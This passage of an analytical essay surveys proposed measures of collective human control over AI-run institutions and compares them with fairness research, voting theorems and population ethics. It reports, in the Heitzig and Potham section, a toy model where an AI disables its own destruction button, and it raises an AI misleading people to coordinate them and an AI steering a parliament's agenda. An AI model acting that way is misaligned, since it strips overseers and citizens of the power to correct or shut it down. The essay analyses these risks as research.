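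Privacy restrictions limited the study to single transcripts, and the researchers chose a definition that could be applied to them. They could not follow a user from one conversation to the next or find out whether any institution responded to what users did, so the study leaves out most of what matters for collective control. Suppose a thousand residents each learn the truth about the forest, work out what they value and submit a comment that expresses it. Under this definition, none of them is situationally disempowered, even if the council has stopped reading comments. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people can see clearly and act on their values while the world remains out of line with those values. They also note that gradual disempowerment could occur with or without situational disempowerment.

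They do suggest one way the two could be connected. Before AI competes with people directly, people working with AI will probably compete with people working without it. If AI distorts the values these teams express in their work, and the teams win because they are faster, the economy and culture could drift away from what people want.

### A formula for human power

A measure of control could instead start from what people can do. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) define power as the ability to attain many different goals. They want AI systems to increase this power without needing to know which goals people have.

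For each person and each possible goal, let *C* be the probability that the person would attain the goal if they tried, reduced by a factor γₕ for every step of delay. The calculation needs a model of how people behave, including their mistakes. A person's power, in bits, is

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*^ζ,

where the sum covers all possible goals. Someone who can reliably attain any one of eight goals has 3 bits of power, because 2³ = 8. The power of a whole population at one moment is

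*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*),

where the sum covers all people. Finally, long-term power is

*L* = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵗ 2^(−η*P*ₜ))^ρ],

where the sum runs from the present (*t* = 0) into the future, and E is an average over the ways the future might go.

Heitzig and Potham derive the general form of these equations from axioms. One axiom is that the total should not depend on who holds which amount of power. The axioms leave six numbers unspecified, and choosing each one is a value judgment.

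| Parameter | Effect of a larger value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| γₕ | Goals that take a long time count for more | How much should distant goals add to a person's power today? |
| ζ | Reliable options count for more than uncertain ones | Is it better to have a few sure choices or many long shots? |
| ξ | The least powerful people count for more | How much may others gain at their expense? |
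| γᵣ | Future power counts for more | What does the present owe the future? |
| η | Periods of low power count for more | Can later freedom make up for a time without it? |
| ρ | Bad possible futures count for more | How much risk to people's power is acceptable? |

Suppose Ana can reliably attain any of eight goals and Ben can attain either of two. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, their combined power is −log₂(2⁻³ + 2⁻¹), or 0.68. The table compares three things an AI system could do.

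| | Ana's goals | Ben's goals | Ana's power | Ben's power | Combined power *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 2 | 3 bits | 1 bit | 0.68 |
| Double Ana's goals | 16 | 2 | 4 bits | 1 bit | 0.83 |
| Double Ben's goals | 8 | 4 | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1.42 |
| Give Ana 1,024 goals and leave Ben one | 1,024 | 1 | 10 bits | 0 bits | just below 0 |

The AI should help Ben. It should not take away his last choice, however much Ana would gain. The number of other people whose gains he is protected against depends on ξ. If everyone starts with two goals and ξ is 1, no gain to one other person can justify leaving Ben with a single goal, but large gains to two others can. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gains to *k* other people can justify leaving him with a single goal if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting him against the gains of a million others would take a ξ of about 20.

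The other parameters matter as much. With ζ = 2, a person with a 50% chance of attaining each of four goals has no more power than someone with one certain outcome. If ζ were close to 1, that person would have almost a full bit more. It is harder to decide how to weigh power now against power later. Suppose the AI could either leave Ana and Ben as they are for two years, or leave Ben only one goal this year and give him eight next year. With γᵣ = 0.9, ρ = 1 and η = 1, *L* is −0.25 for the first option and −0.43 for the second, so the AI should leave them as they are. With η = 0.25, the figures are −0.76 and −0.74, so it should choose the second option.

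Someone also has to list the possible goals. Heitzig and Potham warn that a list may divide some goals into many more variations than others. A list might contain sixteen flavours of ice cream and one political goal, removing the mayor. A person who can get seven of the flavours or remove the mayor has 3 bits of power. If an AI took away the political option and supplied the other nine flavours, the person's power would rise to 4 bits. The paper suggests treating every possible state of the world as a goal, which avoids a separate list. But then the result depends on how finely the designers of the world model divide up its states.

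The formula has a deeper problem as a measure of collective control, because it adds up what individuals can achieve and one voter can achieve very little. Suppose 1,001 people elect a mayor from two candidates, and each of the others is equally likely to vote either way. A voter's favourite then wins about 51% of the time, compared with 50% if the city drew the winner by lot. Counting only the goals of electing one candidate or the other, and with ζ = 2, the voter has −0.93 bits of power with the election and −1 bit with the lottery. Replacing the election with a lottery would barely change the measure, yet the voters together would lose all control over who governs them. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could calculate the power of groups to attain shared goals. By that measure, the 1,001 voters together have 1 bit with the election, because they can choose either candidate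 for certain. The paper does not develop this idea, though it may be what a measure of collective control most needs.

The formula has been tested only with proofs and toy models, and Heitzig and Potham leave trials to a companion paper. Some results are attractive, such as an AI that asks people to confirm important orders in case they have made a mistake, and that avoids overwhelming them with options. Others are worrying. In one model, the AI usually lets a person pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because losing its help would permanently reduce the person's power as the formula defines it. An AI using the formula might also mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to look for such faults, and suggest that an AI should not pursue the formula too single-mindedly, since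 it almost certainly misses some aspects of power.

### Describing what people value

Heitzig also co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*, which takes almost the opposite approach. His formula makes no claim about what people want, while Edelman and colleagues think AI systems and institutions need a much better description of it.

They argue that what people value gets lost as it passes from one level of society to the next. For example, a person joins a social network for meaningful connection, but the recommendation system records engagement, the company counts daily users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each level responds to its own metric, and none of these metrics measures connection.

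Edelman and colleagues blame two common ways of representing values. One is a ranking of preferences, which records what someone chose but not why. A ranking that puts career before family looks the same whether the reason is ambition or social pressure. The other is plain text, such as an instruction to "be helpful". If a student asks an AI for the answers to a take-home exam, that instruction does not determine whether the AI should give the answers, explain the ideas or refuse.

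The proposed alternative is a "thick" model of value. It includes reasons and social meaning, and it limits what can count as a value. The model might exclude things, such as money, that people want only as a means to something else. It might accept a social norm only if a community practises it, or only if people could justify it to one another. It might also require a new value to improve on an old one, for instance by correcting an oversight.

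The best-tested example is moral graph elicitation, a method that Oliver Klingefjord, another of the paper's authors, developed with others. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Someone who begins with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" may end up describing a chance for the girl to talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one such value to another in that situation. These judgments form a network, which an algorithm uses to find the values participants collectively consider wisest.

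In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is encouraging evidence about how people experience the method, but not evidence of control, because the method stops before anyone uses the winning values to change what ChatGPT does. Someone who wants abortion banned might also object that the interview turned their political demand into something more agreeable. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models in general as "still mostly theoretical".

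Edelman and colleagues' proposals for institutions go much further than the evidence. One would have intermediaries negotiate for large groups of consumers and pay companies according to how much customers' lives improved. Another would let AI representatives apply values citizens had already expressed, so that a democracy could respond to fast-moving companies without polling everyone each time. Such a system might serve citizens well, but by the definition in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, they would be in control only if they could also change the goals their representatives pursue. Edelman and colleagues leave several questions open, including how these representatives could remain legitimate while acting too fast for people to supervise.

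### Indicators for a whole society

Governments might prefer a measure more like the unemployment rate. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking human influence separately in the economy, culture and politics. Their economic indicators include AI's share of national income and the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. For politics, they suggest measuring the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether citizens can still understand it.

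*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index for culture. It is a weighted sum of four scores:

index = *w*₁ × production + *w*₂ × selection + *w*₃ × participation + *w*₄ × diversity.

Production is the share of widely consumed works created mainly by people. Selection is the share of distribution and recommendation decisions that people make. Participation reflects how much people interact with other people rather than with AI, and diversity compares the variety of AI-produced and AI-selected culture with that of human culture. The weights add up to 1, and each jurisdiction sets them to match its priorities.

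Suppose a country subsidizes human artists while its media platforms hand all their remaining recommendations to AI.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Selection | 0.2 | 0 |
| Participation | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Diversity | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Index with equal weights** | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **Index with 0.4 on production and 0.2 on the rest** | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| **Index with 0.4 on selection and 0.2 on the rest** | 0.52 | 0.48 |

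The index can rise, fall or stay level depending on the weights, so a government that chose the weights could pick the most flattering result. Publishing the four scores separately would reduce this problem.

Human involvement is also not the same as collective control. A dictatorship that banned AI and employed thousands of censors could score a perfect 1 for production and selection. The index could still help track one country over time, if its politics otherwise stayed the same.

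*The Agentic Economy* (2026) calculates growth rates and measures of concentration from figures that institutions already publish, including AI investment, the share of firms using AI, and numbers of robots. One measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the participants' squared shares. Five companies with 20% of a market each give an index of 0.20, while one with 80% and four with 5% each give 0.65. Such figures can show that economic activity is moving to machines, or that a few firms own most of those machines. The paper does not estimate the effect of AI on jobs or inequality, and its indicators do not measure whether the public can influence any of these firms.

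### Why AI use is a poor proxy

Many of these indicators are hard to interpret because the same level of AI use can go with more human control or less. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, notes that programmers who use AI to write all their code might have lost control over what they build, or might be building exactly what they want much faster. The post suggests interviewing people who use AI in a given job and testing how well they can predict what a system will do. An artist who can realize a particular vision has more control than one who types prompts and picks the best result.

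It also suggests checking whether people merely rubber-stamp AI decisions. Suppose officials at a benefits office approve 98% of an AI system's recommendations. The system may be very good, or the officials may have stopped reading. A tester could slip 50 clearly wrong recommendations into their work. Catching 45 would show that the officials review the recommendations, but if they catch only five, the AI is effectively deciding. As a reply to the post points out, the test has limits because officials may notice a mistake but not act on it for fear of liability, or may act too slowly.

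Such tests matter more once an indicator becomes a target. If a government promised to reduce the share of decisions made by AI, it could require an official to sign every recommendation. The reported share could then fall from 90% to zero without any decision changing. Employers do much the same with a measure of discrimination when they aim only to satisfy the four-fifths ratio. A government that no longer depends on its citizens also has less reason to publish figures showing that their influence is shrinking. Several indicators, some collected by outsiders, would be harder to manipulate than one official number.

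The post also warns against making an AI system maximize a formal measure of power. Someone with a remote control for the universe is not very powerful if none of the buttons are labeled. Heitzig and Potham's formula partly addresses this problem, because a person who does not know what the buttons do is unlikely to achieve any particular goal. But this works only if the AI accurately models what the person knows.

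The simplest option, also suggested in the post, is to ask people whether they feel in control. The Claude study is a reason for caution, because users liked conversations in which they seemed to adopt false beliefs, and most of those who acted on such beliefs expressed no regret. Self-reports may be more reliable when people can see the result, as when a resident asks the council to repair a road.

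### Looking for an independent sign of control

None of these proposals includes a test against independent evidence that people can steer an institution. Sharma and colleagues compared an AI's ratings with a person's ratings of the same transcripts. The survey of moral graph elicitation measured whether people thought the process was fair. Heitzig and Potham proved that their formula follows from their axioms, but not that it measures control in a real city.

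The most direct evidence of collective human control would come from attempts to correct an institution. When Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot went badly, an alderman was able to stop it, and the city council agreed. More than a year earlier, the Participation Council, which represented the people the system would affect, had asked the city to end the project, without success. An index of human influence in Amsterdam's welfare office should reflect both the alderman's success and the Participation Council's failure.

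Researchers could test a proposed indicator of control on many such cases. For example, they could calculate it for 40 public agencies that use AI to different degrees, and record how often each agency corrected a proven mistake and how long it took. If agencies with low scores corrected mistakes just as quickly as those with high scores, the indicator would be measuring something other than control. Counting complaints alone would not be enough, because New York received few complaints about hiring software that applicants often could not detect.

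This approach works less well for a whole society, because there are few countries to compare and researchers cannot wait for a permanent loss of control to find out which indicators predicted it. They could start with states that live on oil revenue, which are a partial precedent. Edelman and colleagues point out that these states have often neglected their citizens despite great wealth, because they do not depend on citizens' work. Researchers could test an indicator of how much a state needs its people by comparing it with how these governments responded to protests, elections and petitions. Oil states differ from other countries in many ways, so a good match would only modestly support using the indicator on AI, but a poor match would be a reason to doubt it.

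## How far does the comparison with fairness hold?

Researchers may be able to use oil states to test an indicator of human control, but fairness research is a better guide to building one. Several researchers connected fairness with AI alignment between 2018 and 2021. Their claims differed, but all concerned the values of AI systems in general, not people's collective control of their institutions.

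### Four claims about fairness and alignment

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) makes the broadest claim, that problems of fairness and bias are "fundamentally alignment problems". It calls an AI system misaligned whenever the system acts on a reward function (a numerical statement of its goal) that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. For example, an employer wants to select people for ability and not for race or sex, but a hiring program's numerical goal fails to express this. Fairness is one case of alignment by this definition, so anything true of alignment in general should already be visible in fairness.

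Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare reward functions with contracts. Someone who agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 rarely writes down what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Courts and shared customs fill the gap. They argue that reward functions will always have similar gaps, and they want AI systems that can fill them from law and culture, as people do.

In *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020) draw a narrower lesson from auditing algorithms for fairness, which is to assess whole institutions and not just the programs inside them. In one of their examples, a child welfare agency introduced a model that flagged high-risk cases more accurately than its existing practice. Caseworkers overrode the model more often than was justified, and the researchers who built it did not yet know why. Osoba and colleagues recommend mapping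 an institution's chain of decisions so that reformers can also repair harm elsewhere in the chain, for example by compensating people the algorithm has wronged. They admit that such research, including their own, often uses the map only to pick individual algorithms to audit.

Dolata and colleagues call algorithmic fairness "just a precursor" to a larger debate about aligning AI with human values. Technical methods could not guarantee fair outcomes at scale in real institutions, and they may also fail to protect other values that algorithms affect. This prediction is reasonable but based on a single case.

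Gabriel (2020) suggests in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the way engineers build AI may influence which values they can give it. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximize a numerical reward, suits moral theories that call for maximizing something, such as total happiness. It is less clear how to make such a system respect rights, which forbid some acts however much good they would do. Fairness research shows a similar pattern, although Gabriel does not mention it. Researchers developed many statistics for comparing groups because these suited the available tools, but gave much less attention to the right to appeal.

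Some recent work applies fairness methods directly to alignment. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a literature survey, describes one group of papers that measure bias in AI models and compare outcomes across demographic groups. It finds that these papers often leave the moral basis for their goals implicit. Many fairness papers before 2016 did the same. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) proposes studying "society-level fairness", meaning the cumulative effect of AI-assisted decisions on inequality in health, wealth and power. Such a study could detect AI moving power from one group to another, but a measure of inequality would not change if everyone lost influence at the same rate.

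### Comparing the two goals

None of these works compares fairness with collective control in detail. The table does so, using the COMPAS score as the example of fairness.

| | Fairness of a risk score | Collective human control |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an identifiable decision? | Yes, a score for each defendant | Often not, because many small changes add up |
| Can anyone check the outcome later? | Yes, imperfectly, from arrests within two years | Partly, from attempts to correct an institution |
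| Is there a second group to compare? | Yes, defendants of another race | Not for humanity as a whole |
| Does existing law define the wrong? | Partly, through laws against discrimination | Only in pieces, such as election law |
| Can one actor fix the fault? | Usually the court or the vendor | Rarely, if competition causes it |
| Does the target stay put? | Usually for long enough to measure it | Perhaps not over decades |

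Without an identifiable decision, it is hard even to agree on what to study. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) finds that researchers use "alignment" to mean at least three things: that a model reliably does its task, that a deployed system does not worsen harmful social trends, or that a very capable future system does not pursue goals that are bad for people. Progress on one can be a setback for another. Making a model hallucinate less could reduce misinformation, but people worried about an AI takeover might object that a more capable model is also better at deceiving its overseers. Fairness researchers also disagreed about definitions, but most applied them to the same table of predictions and outcomes.

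Having a second group to compare can cancel out errors in the data. If the police in Broward County had recorded only half of all reoffending in each racial group, the ratio between the groups' recorded rates would still be correct. A measure of control usually has to compare one year with another, and many things can change in between. If a city corrects 100 of its own mistakes in one year and 80 five years later, residents may have less influence, or the city may be making fewer mistakes. Comparing different institutions in the same year helps, as long as some of them have kept people in charge.

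Existing law gave fairness researchers a list of protected traits, courts that would hear complaints and companies that feared lawsuits. Election law, competition law and open-government law protect parts of collective control, but a country could comply with all of them while its citizens' influence declined. When a fairness definition is incomplete, courts and legislatures can fill the gap, as they do when a contract doesn't mention hurricanes. But people might lose control of those same institutions, so nobody can assume they would fill gaps in a definition of collective control well.

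Faults are also harder to fix in society-level alignment. Amazon could abandon its résumé screener, and Amsterdam could stop Smart Check. But if hospitals replace surgeons because their competitors do, as in Duvenaud's example, a single hospital that keeps its surgeons loses patients and changes little. Osoba and colleagues suggest modelling a regulator as an agent that observes outcomes across a whole population of firms and learns which penalties and rewards improve them. Such a regulator could coordinate hospitals, but it would need something to measure, and it would itself have to remain answerable to the public.

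These differences are smaller for a single institution. A benefits office makes identifiable decisions, it has a manager who can change its procedures, and it can be compared with other offices. The comparison with fairness is therefore stronger for particular agencies and companies than for society as a whole.

### When AI changes the standard

Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for a process in which an AI system changes the preferences and values by which people later judge it. For example, people who deal with AI every day may gradually become more willing to let it act on its own.

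Suppose an AI system makes all of a city's decisions about benefits. In the first year, 40% of residents approve of this, and five years later 70% do. Measured by public approval, the system's alignment has risen by 30 points, although the system has not changed. Residents may have learned from experience that it works well, or they may have forgotten what it was like to argue with an official who could change the decision. Either could produce the same approval figures.

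Fairness has a milder form of this problem. Lending changes borrowers' credit scores, as Liu and colleagues showed, but it does not change the definition of equal opportunity. Dolata and colleagues warn that automated decisions may, over a longer period, change what a society considers fair. ProPublica needed its standard to stay the same only while it compared risk scores with two years of arrests. A study of gradual loss of control might need a standard that stays the same for decades.

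One answer is to set the standard in advance. Großmann recommends this for alignment in general, because otherwise people could call almost any bad result misalignment after the fact. He imagines an AI system that, in 2000, invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If transformers later caused severe harm, it would be odd to call the system misaligned for doing what people wanted at the time.

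A fixed standard suits collective control poorly because people who control an institution must be able to change its goals. It might be better to fix a question about procedure and let opinions vary. The city could ask every year whether residents would be able to return benefit decisions to officials within twelve months if most of them wanted to. The answer does not depend on whether they currently want to. The answer also would not reveal whether an AI system had manipulated residents into never wanting to, so researchers would also have to study how people formed their opinions.

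### From the parts to the whole

Großmann's claim that alignment does not carry over from individual systems to groups has a close parallel in fairness. Dolata and colleagues cite work by Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento on how a system made of fair parts may not be fair. In an invented example, an employer gives two tests to 100 men and 100 women and hires those who pass both.

| | Pass test 1 | Pass test 2 | Pass both |
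|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Women | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Each test satisfies demographic parity, but the employer hires twice as many women as men because the same 50 women pass both tests, while men who pass the first are no more likely than other men to pass the second. An auditor who checked the tests separately would miss this disparity.

Control can fail in the same way. Suppose a landlord will correct a tenant's record only after the credit agency has corrected its own, the agency will do so only after the court has, and the court will act only after the landlord has. The tenant cannot get a mistake corrected anywhere, even though a survey of the three institutions would show that each has a procedure for correcting mistakes.

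Großmann collects several experiments on groups of AI agents. In one, De Marzo and colleagues counted an agent as aligned if it followed its own default opinion, and found that pressure to conform could drive a population to the opposite opinion. In another, Bajaj and colleagues found that changing the order in which agents interacted could substantially alter the group's decision, even with identical models and prompts. Feedback over time can cause similar problems. Großmann cites research on predictive policing, as do Osoba and colleagues, where police find more crime in the places they patrol more, and the program then sends even more police there. If two districts with equal crime start with six patrols and four, and the city keeps moving one patrol to the district with more recorded crime, the first will end up with all ten.

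Some researchers respond by trying to align groups of agents as well as individual ones. Großmann replies that the problem returns at the next level, when these groups interact with human institutions. His argument shows that a guarantee for the parts does not automatically extend to the whole, but it may still be possible to test the whole. In the hiring example, the auditor could count who passes both tests. A whole economy is much harder to test, partly because there is only one.

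### Do the impossibility results recur?

The 2016 theorems concern groups with different base rates, so they do not apply to collective control unless someone defines it using similar statistics. Other impossibility theorems are relevant to collective control, but the impossibilities they prove have different causes.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies two theorems about voting to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a language model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. People disagree, so developers need a rule for combining their judgments. Suppose the model can respond to a political question by refusing, summarizing both sides or giving an opinion. The percentages below come from Mishra's example, but the three responses are invented.

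| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Refuse | Summarize | Opinion |
| 45% | Summarize | Opinion | Refuse |
| 25% | Opinion | Refuse | Summarize |

If the answer with the most first choices wins, the model summarizes. If there is a run-off between the top two, the raters whose first choice was giving an opinion switch to refusing, which wins by 55% to 45%. Comparing the answers in pairs produces no overall winner, because majorities prefer refusing to summarizing, summarizing to giving an opinion, and giving an opinion to refusing.

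In the 1950s the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can avoid all such problems. He required the rule to produce a consistent ranking from any set of individual rankings. If everyone prefers one option to another, the rule should rank it higher. How the rule ranks two options should depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person should always get their way. With three or more options, no rule satisfies all these conditions.

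The economist Amartya Sen proved a related result about personal rights. In a version of his best-known example, an AI tutor can tell crude jokes to Ann, to Bob or to nobody. Ann would most like nobody to hear them, but would rather hear them herself than expose Bob to them. Bob likes the jokes, so he would rather hear them than have nobody hear them, but he would most like Ann to hear them because he would enjoy her discomfort. If each has the right to decide what they hear, Ann's right makes "nobody" beat "Ann", and Bob's makes "Bob" beat "nobody". But both of them prefer "Ann" to "Bob", so every option loses to another, even though the rule respects only two people's rights and one preference they share.

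Mishra concludes that RLHF cannot align a model with everyone, and recommends that developers publish their voting rules and build models for particular groups of users. Publishing the rules is sound advice whatever one thinks of the theorems, since the rule can determine the result. But the general conclusion is too strong. Arrow's theorem uses only the order of people's preferences, not their strength, and Eckersley (2019) points out in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that AI systems may not face this restriction. The theorem also requires a rule that works for all possible rankings, but not all rankings produce a cycle. If the last group in the table ranked summarizing second, summarizing would beat both alternatives. Measuring the strength of preferences, however, requires deciding how to compare one person's strong feelings with another's. Hadfield-Menell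 and Hadfield likewise say that any measure of social welfare will conflict with some people's values.

Mishra does not discuss a troubling implication of Arrow's theorem for collective control. In the example, whoever sets the order of votes can choose the winner. Voters choose between two options first, and then between the winner and the third. If the first vote is between summarizing and giving an opinion, refusing wins in the end. If it is between refusing and summarizing, giving an opinion wins, and if it is between giving an opinion and refusing, summarizing wins. An AI system that set a parliament's agenda could get any of the three results with a majority at every step. A measure that counted only whether majorities approved each decision would show perfect control even if the AI system had chosen the result.

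Eckersley thinks a different family of theorems, from population ethics, is more serious. Population ethics studies how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The table shows a simplified version of one of these theorems. Each person's welfare is a number, which is above zero if their life is worth living.

| | People and their welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
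| World 1 | 10 people at 90 | 900 | 90 |
| World 2 | The same 10 at 91, and 990 others at 1 | 1,900 | 1.9 |
| World 3 | 1,000 people at 2 | 2,000 | 2 |

World 2 seems no worse than world 1, because the original people are better off and the new ones have lives worth living. World 3 seems better than world 2, because it is more equal and has higher total and average welfare. Yet most people think world 1 is better than world 3, where everyone's life is barely worth living. These judgments form a circle, so no formula that ranks all three worlds can fit them all.

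Eckersley proposes building AI systems that can be uncertain about which outcome is better. He proves that such a system must be uncertain about at least two of the three comparisons between worlds 1, 2 and 3. If it accepts that world 2 is at least as good as world 1 and that world 3 is better than world 2, it has to conclude that world 3 is better than world 1. When uncertain, it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearer option, though he considers none of these ideal. Asking a person would at least leave the hardest choices to humans, provided the system did not ask so often that they stopped thinking about their answers.

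| | Base-rate theorems | Arrow's theorem | Population-ethics theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| What conflicts | Statistics about predictions | Conditions on a voting rule | Judgments about which outcome is better |
| What removes the conflict | Equal base rates or perfect prediction | Only two options, or similar enough rankings | Giving up one of the judgments |
| Does it remain if everyone agrees on values? | Yes | No | Yes, if they hold all the judgments |

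Most decisions about who controls an institution do not involve creating people, so the population-ethics theorems apply to collective control only indirectly. Eckersley suspects that there are so many of these theorems because economists and philosophers have modelled wellbeing mathematically for over a century, and that similar conflicts would appear among goals such as freedom, knowledge and fairness. If he is right, there may be no theorems about collective control only because it has not been defined mathematically.

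Some measures of control conflict in ways that are clear without a theorem. One plausible measure is how often a majority gets what it wants, and another is how often a large minority can block a decision that would harm it. When people split 60 to 40 on a question, raising one measure can lower the other. As with fairness, someone would have to decide how much each should count.

### What carries over from the four views

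None of the four views of fairness was about collective control, so each lesson has to survive the differences between the two goals.

Defining fairness mathematically required many similar decisions from which to calculate rates. An agency that handles thousands of complaints has enough cases to do this. It could promise, for example, to correct 90% of proven mistakes within 30 days, and outsiders could check whether it did. There are too few societies to calculate a meaningful rate, and even if every agency kept its promise, the tenant with three records might be no better off. This lesson therefore carries over to institutions but not to society as a whole.

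The lesson that people should choose openly between conflicting measures carries over well, but the choice is harder. A court choosing between error rates can leave the decision to a legislature, whereas people choosing a measure of collective control have to ask whether they still control that legislature. Gabriel would look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can all accept as fair, rather than for the one true morality. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but notes that it shifts the difficulty to defining a fair process. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) accepts this shift and argues that alignment research should expand beyond objective functions to decision procedures, oversight and collective control.

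Judging decisions by their consequences is less reliable in society-level alignment than in lending or health care. A population could be healthy, wealthy and satisfied while having no way to change how it is governed. If researchers infer welfare from people's preferences, target shift can also distort the results. Researchers who judge by consequences could count the ability to correct mistakes as a consequence, or estimate how much welfare people would lose if a well-run institution later began acting against their interests, though that estimate would be mostly guesswork.

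The most relevant lesson comes from the critics who wanted to study the whole social system, because collective control is a property of institutions. They advised adding the missing parts to the model, but it isn't obvious where to stop when the system is a whole society. They also advised asking whether to build a system at all. Deciding against AI may be harder for a country than deciding against a risk score is for a county, because the country may fall behind others economically or militarily. Declining AI may therefore require an agreement between governments.

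### Whether a partial measure would help or mislead

A hopeful reader could point out that fairness measures were useful even though they were incomplete. The error rates ProPublica reported drew attention to a real problem, even though they did not define justice. Measures of how quickly agencies correct mistakes, or how often officials overrule software, could similarly draw attention to problems with control. Economists have also found that leaving a contract incomplete on purpose can be better if the parties expect to learn more and renegotiate. A government could likewise adopt a few measures of control, expecting to learn more, and set a date for replacing them.

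A sceptic could reply that a partial measure of control would mislead people more than a partial measure of fairness does. Suppose people influence their society through ten channels, each scored 50, and a government measures only three. If those three rise to 60 and the other seven fall to 40, the government will report a ten-point improvement even though the average across all ten has fallen to 46. Similar mistakes occurred in fairness, but outsiders could find them. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the fault in the health score by comparing it with patients' illnesses. No equivalent record of people's influence exists yet, and if the loss became permanent, it would be too late to correct the mistake.

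Narayanan thinks that treating justice as a question of fairness gave academic discussions an "illusion of moral clarity". A government or an AI company could use a favourable control score for publicity, as vendors of hiring software have done with bias audits.

The sceptic's argument is strongest against treating a good score as proof that people are in control. Officials may catch most of the errors that a tester plants in an AI system's recommendations while residents still have no way to change what the office is trying to do. The argument is much weaker against treating a bad score as a warning, because officials who miss most of the planted errors are failing at oversight, whatever the scores on other measures.
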